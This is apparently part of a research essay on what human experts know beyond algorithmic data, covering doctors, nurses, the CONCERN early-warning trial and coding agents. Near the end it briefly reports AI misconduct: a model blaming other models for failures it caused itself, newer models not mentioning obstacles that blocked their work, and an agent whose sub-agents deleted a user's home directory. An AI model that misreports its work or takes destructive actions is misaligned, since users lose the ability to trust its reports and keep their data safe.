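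The most contentious feature is the separation of information between the tool and the workers. The Colorado agency kept the tool's inputs narrow, partly to remind workers that their diligence still mattered. Grimon and Mills suggest that giving an algorithm more data does not always improve the decisions workers make with it. If the score included the allegation, it would probably predict better, but workers might listen less carefully to the call.

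But a system that never receives the allegation can't alert a tired team to a detail in it. Language models can now read a hotline worker's notes, so an agency no longer has a technical reason to leave the allegation out. It could find out whether including it helps by giving some teams a score based on history alone and others a score that also uses the call, then comparing what happens to the children.

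## What doctors and nurses know that hospital data leave out

The child-protection workers in Colorado had private information that was easy to identify, because it was the call that had just come in. A doctor who keeps a patient in hospital may be relying on equally useful information or only on habit, and the records rarely show which. Comparing the doctor's accuracy with an algorithm's doesn't settle the question, because the doctor can know something the algorithm lacks and still predict less well.

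### A worse forecaster who knows more

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show how this can happen with a made-up example that uses the notation of the first section:

Y = X + U + noise

X can be anything from −2 to 2 and U anything from −1 to 1. The algorithm sees only X and predicts that Y will equal X, which is the best anyone can do without U. The expert sees both but uses them crudely, noticing only whether each is positive or negative:

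expert's forecast = sign(X) + sign(U) + the expert's own noise

Here sign(X) is +1 if X is positive and −1 if it is negative. If X is 0.2 and U is 0.3, then Y is 0.5 before noise. The algorithm predicts 0.2, which is close, while the expert predicts 2.

In simulations, the algorithm's average squared error was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67. Rescaling the expert's forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible reduced the expert's error only to 1.92. A manager who looked at these figures would probably replace the expert, even though the forecasts still contain information about U. Someone who knew the expert's habits could subtract sign(X) from each forecast, add a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's prediction, and reduce the error from 1.33 to about 1.21.

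Another expert might ignore U and forecast from sign(X) alone. This expert would also perform worse than the algorithm but would have nothing to add to it. The manager needs to tell the two experts apart without any data on U.

### Swapping the doctors' decisions

Alur and colleagues use a five-step test to check whether doctors' decisions help to predict outcomes among patients who are identical in X.

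1. Pair up patients whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the doctors' errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients, but leave their outcomes as they were.
4. Count the errors again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and work out how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

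The share in the last step is the p-value. If the doctors know nothing beyond X, it doesn't matter which of two patients with the same X gets which decision, so the real decisions should do about as well as the shuffled ones. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, the doctors must have told apart patients who look the same in the data.

For a yes-or-no decision, swapping the doctors' decisions about two patients changes the number of errors only if the decisions differed and so did the patients' outcomes. If the doctors admitted the patient who turned out to need hospital care and sent the other home, the swap creates two errors. If they did the reverse, it removes two.

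### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. Guidelines recommend using the Glasgow-Blatchford risk score for this decision. It combines nine facts, such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted, into a number from 0 to 23. Patients who score 0 or 1 can usually go home.

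The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as a mistake if the patient died or came back with bleeding within 30 days. By this standard, about 42 percent of patients needed to be in hospital. The table compares the doctors with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

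| Who decides | Patients admitted | Share of those needing hospital who were admitted | Share of the others sent home | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The doctors were deliberately cautious, because sending home a patient who then bleeds to death is far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. A cut-off of 1 or 2 still missed few patients and avoided many admissions, so overall the score did at least as well as the doctors.

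The swap test nevertheless showed that the doctors had information the score lacked. The next table shows the results for different numbers of pairs, starting with the most closely matched.

| Pairs | Pairs the doctors got the right way round | Pairs they got the wrong way round | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
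| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

In the first 1,000 pairs, both patients had the same nine facts. A swap would change the number of errors in only 44 of these pairs. Doctors who knew nothing beyond the nine facts would get about half of the 44 the right way round. The actual doctors got 42, which without further knowledge would be as unlikely as 42 heads in 44 coin tosses.

### How far the result goes

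The p-value doesn't measure how useful the doctors' knowledge is. It fell from 0.061 to below 0.001 as the researchers added pairs, although the doctors were no more skilled in the larger sample. The test also can't identify the patients for whom a doctor's opinion matters most. It shows only that the opinion contains some information, which is necessary for complementarity but doesn't guarantee it.

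Private information here means anything outside the nine facts. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but don't count towards the score. A doctor can find out whether a patient takes them by asking, and sometimes by checking the record. The result therefore rules out replacing the doctors with any algorithm that uses only those nine facts. A model that used the whole record might have access to much of what the doctors knew, and none of that knowledge has to be tacit.

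The decision to admit may also have affected the outcome. Patients can have an urgent procedure in hospital only if a doctor admits them, so of two equally ill patients, the admitted one might get a procedure that the other managed without. The doctors would then look perceptive even though there was no difference in illness to notice. Alur and colleagues consider this a limited problem because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and because their data showed which patients came back. But the data included only returns to the same hospital group. If someone went home, bled again and went elsewhere, the decision to send them home looked correct in the data.

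The test also needs a lot of cases. In simulations with 1,200 cases, it usually detected an expert who ordered 60 percent of pairs correctly. With 200 cases, the expert had to order about 75 percent correctly. A small clinic that finds no evidence of private knowledge therefore can't conclude that its doctors have none.

Poor matches cause the opposite error. Alur and colleagues simulated an expert with no private information and forced the test to pair all 500 cases, however different they were. The test wrongly detected expertise every time. This is a serious problem for hospitals with detailed data, because the more facts they record about each patient, the harder it is to find two patients who match.

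### Groups of patients that algorithms cannot separate

Even with only nine facts about each patient, it is hard to find out which patients benefit from a doctor's opinion. Sorting 2,893 of the bleeding patients by those facts gave 669 groups whose members matched on all nine, and most groups had only a handful of patients. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) therefore used larger groups, in which patients could differ on those facts as long as no algorithm of a chosen type could use the differences to make much better predictions.

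The researchers chose simple decision trees that ask at most three yes-or-no questions about a patient. This left seven groups, and within each they checked whether the doctors' decisions still went along with the outcomes. If they do, even a simple correction based on the doctor's decision will beat every algorithm of that type. The average squared error falls by at least

4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α

Here Ŷ is the doctor's decision, Cov(Y, Ŷ) is its covariance with the outcome within the group, and α is the small amount of predictive power the algorithms still have there. Suppose half of a group needs hospital care and doctors admit half, making the right decision 70 percent of the time. The covariance is then 0.10, so if α is close to zero, using the doctors' decisions reduces the error by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

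The doctors' decisions carried extra information in some groups, especially one in the middle of the risk range. The doctors admitted everyone in the highest-risk group, so their decisions could not distinguish one patient from another there. Across all 724 patients the researchers set aside for testing, adding the doctors' decisions reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant. So the first study's very small p-value is compatible with a modest average gain.

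The gain may be larger if the hospital uses doctors selectively. For each group of patients, Alur and colleagues considered admitting everyone, sending everyone home, or letting the doctor decide, and they examined every combination of these choices. In one combination, doctors decided only for the middle group, and 86 percent of decisions were automated. This policy admitted 54 percent of patients who didn't need hospital care, compared with 77 percent for doctors alone. But it also admitted fewer of the patients who did need it, 97.4 percent compared with the doctors' 99.7 percent. If the test patients needed hospital care as often as the rest, the policy missed about eight people and the doctors missed one.

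Under the guidelines, such a rule should catch at least 99 percent, so the researchers warn against using this one for real patients. They also chose it from 2,187 options after seeing how each performed on the test patients, so it would probably perform worse on new patients. The groups also depend on the choice of algorithm. A more complex model might distinguish between patients whom a three-question tree groups together, which could shrink the doctors' advantage.

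### Radiologists who know the patient's history

A hospital could try to combine the two kinds of knowledge by showing doctors the algorithm's prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by having radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have.

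The history improved the radiologists' assessments, so it was valuable private information. The AI's predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as separate evidence, although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it.

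A clinical history is mostly codified knowledge, so a model that reads medical images lacks it only until someone connects the model to the patient's records. A nurse's feeling that a patient is getting worse is harder to pass on to a model.

### Asking nurses whether they are worried

Nurses spend more time with hospital patients than any other staff do, and they often sense trouble before the measurements change. Some hospitals let a nurse call for urgent help because of worry alone. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, analysed 22 articles on such worry and found that it depends on knowing the patient well enough to sense what is normal for them. At one hospital they describe, worry rather than a measured trigger prompted nearly a quarter of the calls to the rapid response team, which treats patients whose condition suddenly worsens.

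Asking nurses to report their worry can fail when they are unable to justify it or are afraid to raise it. Byrne and colleagues cite a study in which many nurses did not call the team even though they were worried and knew that the patient met the criteria.

Some of the signs that worry nurses can be recorded on a form. Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients*, examined the records of 4,581 patients for whom nurses at a Californian hospital had called the rapid response team. They compared the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which uses vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, with eight signs a nurse can observe without equipment. These included cold skin, laboured breathing, confusion, and a fingertip that stays pale for more than three seconds after someone presses it. The eight signs predicted death within 24 hours with an AUC of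 0.79, compared with 0.70 for NEWS.

The comparison somewhat favours the eight observations, because the researchers tested them on the same patients they had used to choose and weight them. All the patients were also ill enough for someone to have called the team. Still, the result suggests that some of what people call a nurse's intuition consists of signs that a hospital could list and teach. Forms will not capture the rest, and filling in more of them takes time away from patients.

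### Reading worry from the chart

The CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) early warning system infers when nurses are worried from what they do, without asking them. Hospitals require nurses to record certain measurements at set times. A worried nurse does more than the rules require, for example by checking a patient's blood pressure at three in the morning. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that looks for such departures from routine.

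The model mostly uses the number and timing of entries over the previous 12 hours, not the values in them, so a pulse of 70 counts the same as a pulse of 130. It tracks 15 kinds of entry, including measurements, comments on measurements, medicines given as needed and scheduled medicines that the nurse decided to withhold. For each kind, it distinguishes between usual and unusual times of day. It also looks for 21 topics, such as confusion or chest pain, in notes that nurses had already written for other reasons.

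The developers needed nurses to explain what the patterns meant. Comments on blood oxygen were a strong warning sign. Nurses said they often write one when they have to keep turning up a patient's oxygen supply to hold the reading at a normal level. Such a patient is getting worse, even though the reading alone looks stable. Extra entries for breathing rate are also informative, because this is the one vital sign that nurses usually have to count themselves.

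CONCERN updates its assessment every hour and shows it to the patient's nurses and doctors as a green, yellow or red icon in the electronic record. Anyone on the team can click the icon to see the reasons. The nurse usually already knows that the patient is at risk, so the main benefit is that the doctors find out too.

The customer support assistant learned some of the skilled agents' habits and could then suggest replies to others. CONCERN, by contrast, learns to recognise when a nurse has noticed something, not when a patient looks unwell, so it depends on a nurse's observation every time. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions.

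The worry may sometimes start with someone other than the nurse. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher who was not one of the trial's authors, points out that a relative may have rushed out to find the nurse, or an assistant may have decided to take extra readings. The chart may therefore reflect the local knowledge of people who never write in it.

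### Charting compared with vital signs

Nurses' charting is useful as private information only if it predicts something that vital signs don't. Rossetti and colleagues put CONCERN and two scores that use vital signs, NEWS and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), into one statistical model. With the other scores held constant, patients with a red CONCERN rating had serious events at 6.7 times the rate of patients with a green one. A high MEWS or NEWS was associated with a rate at most 1.7 times as high.

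They also report that CONCERN has a lead of 42 hours, meaning that a red rating predicted events 48 hours later about as well as a high score on the other two systems predicted events 6 hours later. It doesn't mean that CONCERN warns staff 42 hours earlier about each patient.

Part of this advantage may be circular. The serious events included calls to the rapid response team and unplanned transfers to intensive care, as well as deaths and cardiac arrests. A worried nurse checks the patient more often and is also more likely to call the team. The charting would then predict the nurse's own call, even if the worry was unfounded.

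In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026), Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting only death and cardiac arrest. They used records of 63,285 intensive care patients from a database covering 208 American hospitals. Their models predicted these events 12 hours ahead from vital signs, the number of entries staff had made in the previous day, or both. They judged the models mainly by the F-measure, which is high only if a model catches many of the patients who deteriorate and raises few false alarms.

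| Information used | F-measure | Share of deteriorating patients caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs (MEWS) | 0.16 | 24% | 12% |
| Number of entries | 0.19 | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 0.25 | 28% | 26% |

About one alarm in four was correct with both kinds of information, compared with one in eight with vital signs alone. All three models still missed more than 70 percent of the patients who deteriorated.

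The study is stronger evidence that vital signs add something to nurses' charting than that charting adds something to vital signs. The model that counted entries and the combined model both learned from the data how much weight to give each item, so the increase from 0.19 to 0.25 shows fairly clearly what vital signs add. The vital-signs model was a standard score with a fixed cut-off, so the increase from 0.16 to 0.25 mixes the value of the charting with the value of training a model.

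Counting entries is also a crude way to detect worry, because doctors order more frequent checks for sicker patients and nurses carry out those orders whether or not they are worried. CONCERN can partly allow for this by factoring in checks made at unusual times, but the database Wan and colleagues used leaves out the time of day to protect patients' identities. They also tested a much simpler model than the one hospitals use, so their results may understate what CONCERN can do.

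### A trial in 74 hospital units

Predicting that a patient will get worse helps only if somebody acts on the prediction. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested this in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Staff could see the CONCERN rating in 37 randomly chosen units but not in the other 37. The trial lasted a year in each of the hospitals' two health systems and covered 60,893 hospital stays. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2025.

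| Outcome | Change with CONCERN |
|---|---|
| Risk of death in hospital | 35.6% lower |
| Risk of sepsis | 7.5% lower |
| Risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care | 24.9% higher |
| Cardiac arrest | No significant difference |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | No significant difference |

Deaths plausibly fell by between 22 and 47 percent. Stays were also shorter. The headline reduction is 11.2 percent, but the adjusted estimate and the average stays (158 hours with CONCERN and 173 without) both give about 8.6 percent.

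The rise in transfers is consistent with staff acting sooner, since moving a patient to intensive care early can prevent a death on the ward. Some of those patients might have recovered without the transfer. Gleason asks in the UCSF CODEX interview whether every such rescue "was ever going to be needed".

The transfers matter more because the trial followed each patient only until the first serious event. If a patient had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and died there a week later, the main analysis counted the transfer but not the death. More transfers would therefore lower the recorded number of deaths even if the same number of people died.

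This probably doesn't explain the whole result. The adjusted estimates imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than the units with CONCERN would otherwise have had, so the gain would disappear only if nearly all of those extra patients died after their transfer. Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* summarises a later analysis of 1,013 stays with unplanned transfers, in which patients from units with CONCERN were less likely to die than those from other units. That is reassuring, but the death rate among transferred patients would also be lower if units with CONCERN were transferring people who were less ill. A count of all deaths in hospital, including those after a transfer, would be more convincing.

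The trial is good evidence that the whole CONCERN package, including the display and the attention it drew, helped patients. But it compared CONCERN with usual care, not with a similar icon that used vital signs, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from nurses' private knowledge. Hospitals could find out by giving some units an icon that uses only vital signs and other units one that also uses charting.

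The doctors and nurses in the trial kept all their authority, since the icon came with no recommendation and they could ignore it. CONCERN helped them share what they knew, which is different from delegating the decision to AI.

### When monitors do the charting

CONCERN depends on nurses choosing what to record. Hospitals are increasingly connecting bedside monitors directly to the electronic record. A monitor can add a pulse reading every minute for every patient, and the number of readings then no longer indicates whether a nurse is worried.

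Rossetti and colleagues expect nurses to respond by writing more comments on the automatic readings, and they plan to adapt the model, but they have no data on this yet. Of the 15 kinds of entry in their 2021 model, seven concern how often nurses take measurements and would lose most of their meaning. The other eight are comments, notes and decisions about medicines. If a language model also drafts the notes and comments, they will partly reflect how the software writes instead of the nurse's concern. Decisions to withhold a medicine or give an extra one would be the most durable signal, because someone still has to make them.

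Reducing paperwork need not weaken the signal from nurses' voluntary entries. Rossetti also chairs a campaign by AMIA, a health informatics association, to reduce the time clinicians spend on documentation. If a hospital drops entries that nurses make only because the rules require them, the voluntary ones may stand out more. A new rule requiring hourly checks for every patient would have the opposite effect, because a worried nurse's extra checks would look routine.

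Automatic monitoring also gives the system more data, even as it removes traces of what nurses know that the data leave out. A continuous record of pulse and breathing may reveal changes that nurses used to catch with extra checks. But it can't show that a patient has become unusually quiet, so whether the added data make up for the loss depends on what the nurses had been noticing.

The signal can also fail on a busy ward. Gleason notes that nurses with very sick patients may take every reading on time but enter them hours later. The system would then have few entries for the patients who need attention most. Rossetti and colleagues say that software can detect late entries, but that doesn't help a doctor who saw a green icon before the readings were entered. CONCERN still seems to have helped in its trial, which took place during the pandemic, when many hospitals were short of staff.

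### When nurses know that software reads their charting

Nurses in the trial could see the icon and the reasons for it, so they could have learned how their charting affected it. The benefit appeared anyway, which suggests that this knowledge doesn't quickly ruin the signal. But a year may be too short to see charting habits change.

Nurses who understand the system might make extra entries on purpose to get a doctor's attention. Gleason sees this as a possible advantage because it gives them an effective way to show worry, which could especially help those who are afraid to speak up. But if doctors are slow to respond to a yellow icon, nurses may start charting more than they need to, just to turn it red. Doctors would then learn to take red less seriously. The entries would also become deliberate messages and would no longer capture concerns that nurses had not yet put into words.

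A different problem could arise if nurses trust the icon too much. A nurse with a slight doubt about a patient might see green and decide against an extra check. The icon would then stay green because the nurse had trusted it and skipped the check, yet both the nurse and the doctor would take it as a sign that all is well. Newly qualified nurses may be most at risk because they have less experience to draw on when questioning the icon.

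Hospitals could test for these changes by adapting the method that Alur and colleagues used on doctors. They would pair patients with the same vital signs and swap their CONCERN ratings. Staff in some units would have to be unable to see the ratings, because a warning that leads to treatment may prevent the event it predicted. If the real ratings no longer predicted events better than the swapped ones after a hospital installed automatic monitors, the nurses might know as much as before, but their charting would no longer provide CONCERN with that information.

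## Coding agents and project knowledge nobody wrote down

CONCERN works because worried nurses leave extra entries in the chart. Programmers record far more. A typical software project keeps every past version of its code, a message about each change, the arguments over proposed changes, and automatic tests of what the program should do. If there were any line of work in which an AI system could learn everything it needs from records alone, software would be a good candidate.

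### What a coding agent can see

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it search a project's files, edit them and run commands. It reads the files that look relevant to its task, makes a change, runs the tests, reads any error messages and tries again. Some companies already rely on such agents for most of their code. Anthropic reported that its agent, Claude Code, had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's own codebase as of May 2026, according to Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*

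A model's training covers programming languages, popular public libraries and the customs of open-source projects. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) points out that it covers almost nothing about a company's private systems. The agent has to get everything else as text while it works. It reads source files and the instruction files where developers have written down the project's rules, and it may search company documents. It can also ask the user questions if the agent's developers allow it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so even recorded knowledge is useless unless the agent finds it and has room for it.

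Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a shop's payment code. The agent finds a two-second pause before each repeated attempt to charge a card. No comment explains the pause and no test covers it, so the agent removes it, and all the tests pass. But the bank blocks any shop that retries sooner, as a programmer learned in a phone call years ago. In the notation of the first section, the code and tests are X and the phone call is U. A better model might infer that the pause probably has a purpose, but it couldn't determine that purpose from these files.

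In a July 2026 keynote, *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineering researcher Mary Shaw argued that reasons like this one mostly stay in people's heads (Shaw, 2026). Documentation is hard to write and soon out of date, yet nothing else records why designers made the trade-offs they did. Shaw mentions several papers from a 2026 conference that used AI to reconstruct a system's design from its code. The AI was largely successful at recovering the modules and their dependencies, but not the ideas that led to that structure.

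Code also doesn't reveal everyone who depends on it. Shaw describes a component for measuring semiconductor wafers that collected some data only for its own use. When its developer changed what it collected, other teams complained because they had come to rely on that data. An agent with access only to that component would have had no warning that the change would affect them.

It is also hard to know what reviewers will accept. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria miss part of what decides whether maintainers merge a change. An interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study called the missing quality "taste", and said that very senior developers know where to make a change and what kind of change would be a good solution. Taste is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, and a model may learn some of it from past reviews. The reason for the two-second pause is different because a model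 could be told it in one sentence but could not infer it from other examples, however many it saw.

### Twenty people who build coding agents

Between February and May 2026, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who built software engineering agents or the systems that support them. The interviewees came from 12 organisations, and 15 of the 20 worked at large technology companies. Each interview lasted 60 to 75 minutes. The researchers then surveyed 80 other people who had built such agents.

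Interviewees said that much of the project knowledge their agents needed had never been recorded, including the reasons for designs, old constraints and local conventions. One said that a person puzzled by some code can ask the developer who wrote it, "but the model has no way to ask". Better search doesn't solve this, because it can only find text that exists. Loading more of the project into the model could even make things worse by making the relevant information harder to pick out.

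These agents lack a way to ask because of how people set them up, and some teams had already changed that. They configured their agents to pause instead of guessing when the agents turned out to lack knowledge they needed. A developer could then find the person who knew and turn the answer into instructions. In the survey, 83.5 percent rated this practice effective.

These ratings are the opinions of people who build agents, and Lyu and colleagues did not measure how often agents paused when they should have. An agent can pause only if it notices that something is missing. In the payment example, nothing would prompt the agent to notice, because the pause in the code looks wasteful and the tests pass without it.

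Although the agents lacked some project knowledge, 16 of the 20 interviewees said that the agents had made writing code faster, and none said slower.

### The slowdown of 2025

A randomised trial had found the opposite a year earlier. METR (2026), the nonprofit research organisation that ran it, describes the result as a 20 percent slowdown among experienced open-source developers who used AI tools between February and June 2025. (The original estimate was 19 percent.)

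The trial's 16 developers, who had an average of five years' experience according to Fortune, worked on major projects they already knew well. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting big jobs into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. The developers had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20 percent, although it had actually slowed them down.

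Unwritten project knowledge was one of several likely causes of the slowdown. Developers said the AI lacked knowledge they had about the project, such as that an odd-looking line had to stay for the program to keep working with older data. But the projects were also large and complicated, the AI's suggestions were often unusable, and the developers were too optimistic about when it would help. They also knew their code so well that even a fully informed assistant might have had little to add. METR did not vary how much the AI knew about a project, so the trial can't show how much of the slowdown came from missing knowledge.

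METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. With AI, returning developers finished tasks in an estimated 18 percent less time and new recruits in 4 percent less, but neither result was clearly different from no effect. In February 2026, METR said it considered the data unreliable because more and more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the estimates probably understate the time saved. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR as saying that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

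Models have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown describes only the tools of early 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. But Lyu and colleagues' interviewees repeated the developers' complaint about missing context in 2026, even though agents were saving them time. METR's long tasks can't show whether that complaint still matters, because they have checkable answers, and a fair test has to supply the facts needed to reach them.

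### Real work at Epoch

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own work, for which some of the relevant knowledge may be known only to its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, drafting a short research article and planning an experiment. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received about the same context as a new employee would, and had one attempt without human help.

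Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed broader judgment. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six newer models in November and none met the employee standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

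The published examples mostly suggest that the shortfall comes from weak judgment rather than a lack of unwritten project knowledge. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' responses so tightly that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, although the cause was a setting it had chosen itself and no colleague's knowledge was needed to identify it. In the November round, models also tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and prefer their own output to better human work.

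The graphic is a less clear-cut case. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. The designer's sense of what to leave out is probably tacit. Epoch had tried to convey it by showing examples, as Polanyi's teachers did, but the model did not learn enough from them.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65 percent in the October round, and its successor scored about 82 percent in a round a month later. If the tasks and context were comparable, missing knowledge cannot explain the 17-point gain, because the newer model had the same information. In that case, the earlier model was well below V(X), the first section's notation for the best result possible with the data it had.

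The remaining 18 points could be either. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor, but not as well as an employee. A contractor also lacks much of the organisation's internal knowledge, so part of the remaining gap on that task may be things people learn by working at Epoch. A new employee with these files would normally spend much of the first week asking questions. To test how much this knowledge matters, Epoch could let the models message a colleague in half of the runs. It could also give the same files to skilled outsiders who are not allowed to ask anyone.

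### Leaving out a fact on purpose

Most tests of AI at work can't show whether a model notices a gap, because they try not to leave one. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, is typical. Its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job, as Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

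OpenAI also tried a variant of GDPval with shorter instructions, which left out details such as where to find certain data in the attached files and how to format the result. The model did worse, but it could still find some of the missing details in the files, and an experienced professional might have guessed others. The variant therefore tests how well a model finds or infers context more than whether it recognises that it needs to ask a person.

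*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, a 2025 study by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, tested coding agents on descriptions of real software problems with important details removed. Some agents had to work from the vague description, while others could question a simulated user who had the full one. Being able to ask raised the rate of solved problems by as much as 74 percent. But the models were poor at telling vague descriptions from complete ones, and usually went ahead without asking unless their instructions encouraged questions.

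Models can also have trouble knowing what to ask. In *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), each problem lacks exactly one fact, and the model has to choose the question that would supply it. The best models chose correctly more than 80 percent of the time in simple mathematics but only 40 to 50 percent in logic and planning. They sometimes chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when nothing was missing.

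The models in both studies are far behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. Both tests also made asking easy. In a real project, somebody has to find out who knows the answer, and answering each question takes that person's time.

An agent may also discover a gap and not mention it. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two of its tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did take fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. A user who isn't told that a file is missing has no reason to look for it, even if they could supply it in a minute. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the problem, which suggests the models could report obstacles but didn't do so reliably by default.

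### Skill files and project instructions

If an agent doesn't ask, developers can try to tell it in advance what it needs to know. Many projects now contain a file called AGENTS.md, or something similar, which an agent reads before it starts work. A skill file covers one kind of job, such as releasing a new version, and the agent loads it only for that job. In the payment example, one line would be enough: "Keep the two-second pause, because the bank blocks faster retries."

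Bakal, who works at Yahoo, describes 87 such skills in use there. Each sets out what the job is for, the steps and tools to use, any restrictions and what to do next. It can also include a script that checks whether the result meets the company's standards. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. That estimate needs a check against measured work, because developers in METR's study believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

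Studies of project instruction files have found mixed results. Bakal cites one study in which the files cut agents' running time by 28 percent, and another in which they reduced the share of tasks that agents completed successfully and raised costs by more than 20 percent. Bakal's explanation is that well-structured files help and poorly structured ones do harm. The files may also differ in how much new information they add. A file that describes what the agent can already see in the code gives it more to read but tells it nothing new, so a file has to contain some of U to be worth including.

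The people who write the file therefore have to know which of the things they take for granted are missing from the code. DEC's experts had the same difficulty with R1 and could often supply a rule only after the program had made a mistake. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar outside software. In a project on predicting financial distress, auditors found inconsistencies in their office's written criteria only when they worked with the AI model, and then refined the criteria. A sensible time to add a line to a skill file is thus just after an agent makes a mistake, provided the person correcting it records the reason as well as the correction. Some people may prefer not to do this if they think the file will help to replace them.

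Skill files also go out of date. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described rules written to make up for a weak model's faults that later held back a stronger one. A rule without a stated reason is especially hard to remove, because nobody can tell whether it still serves a purpose. If the bank changes its policy, developers will know what to check if the file mentions the bank, but a file that only forbids shortening the pause may keep the delay in place for years.

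Writing a rule down also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. One interviewee described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. For serious risks, Lyu and colleagues recommend restrictions that don't rely on instructions, such as limiting which files an agent can access or requiring a person's approval. A company that knows which actions would do the most damage can restrict them even if it can't list all the knowledge its agents lack.

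### Rewrites that succeeded

Engineers have successfully used agents to rewrite some very large programs, even though nobody could have written down everything about those programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust. The old version had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The engineer who did most of the work, with a team's support, estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

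These cases are evidence against any general claim that agents need the knowledge in developers' heads to handle large systems. When the aim is to reproduce an existing program, the old version is a detailed record of what the new one should do. If an agent is unsure how the program should respond to an unusual input, it can run the old version and see. Tests automate many of these comparisons. An agent translating the payment code would keep the two-second pause because the old code has it, without having to know about the bank.

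A rewrite still depends on how much the tests cover. If they check only the data a component officially provides, a new version could pass them all and still break the work of teams that use something else, as in Shaw's wafer example. Tests can also enforce outdated requirements. Some of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees complained that old tests rejected equally good or better solutions for this reason. Both rewrites also had engineers in charge who could notice such problems.

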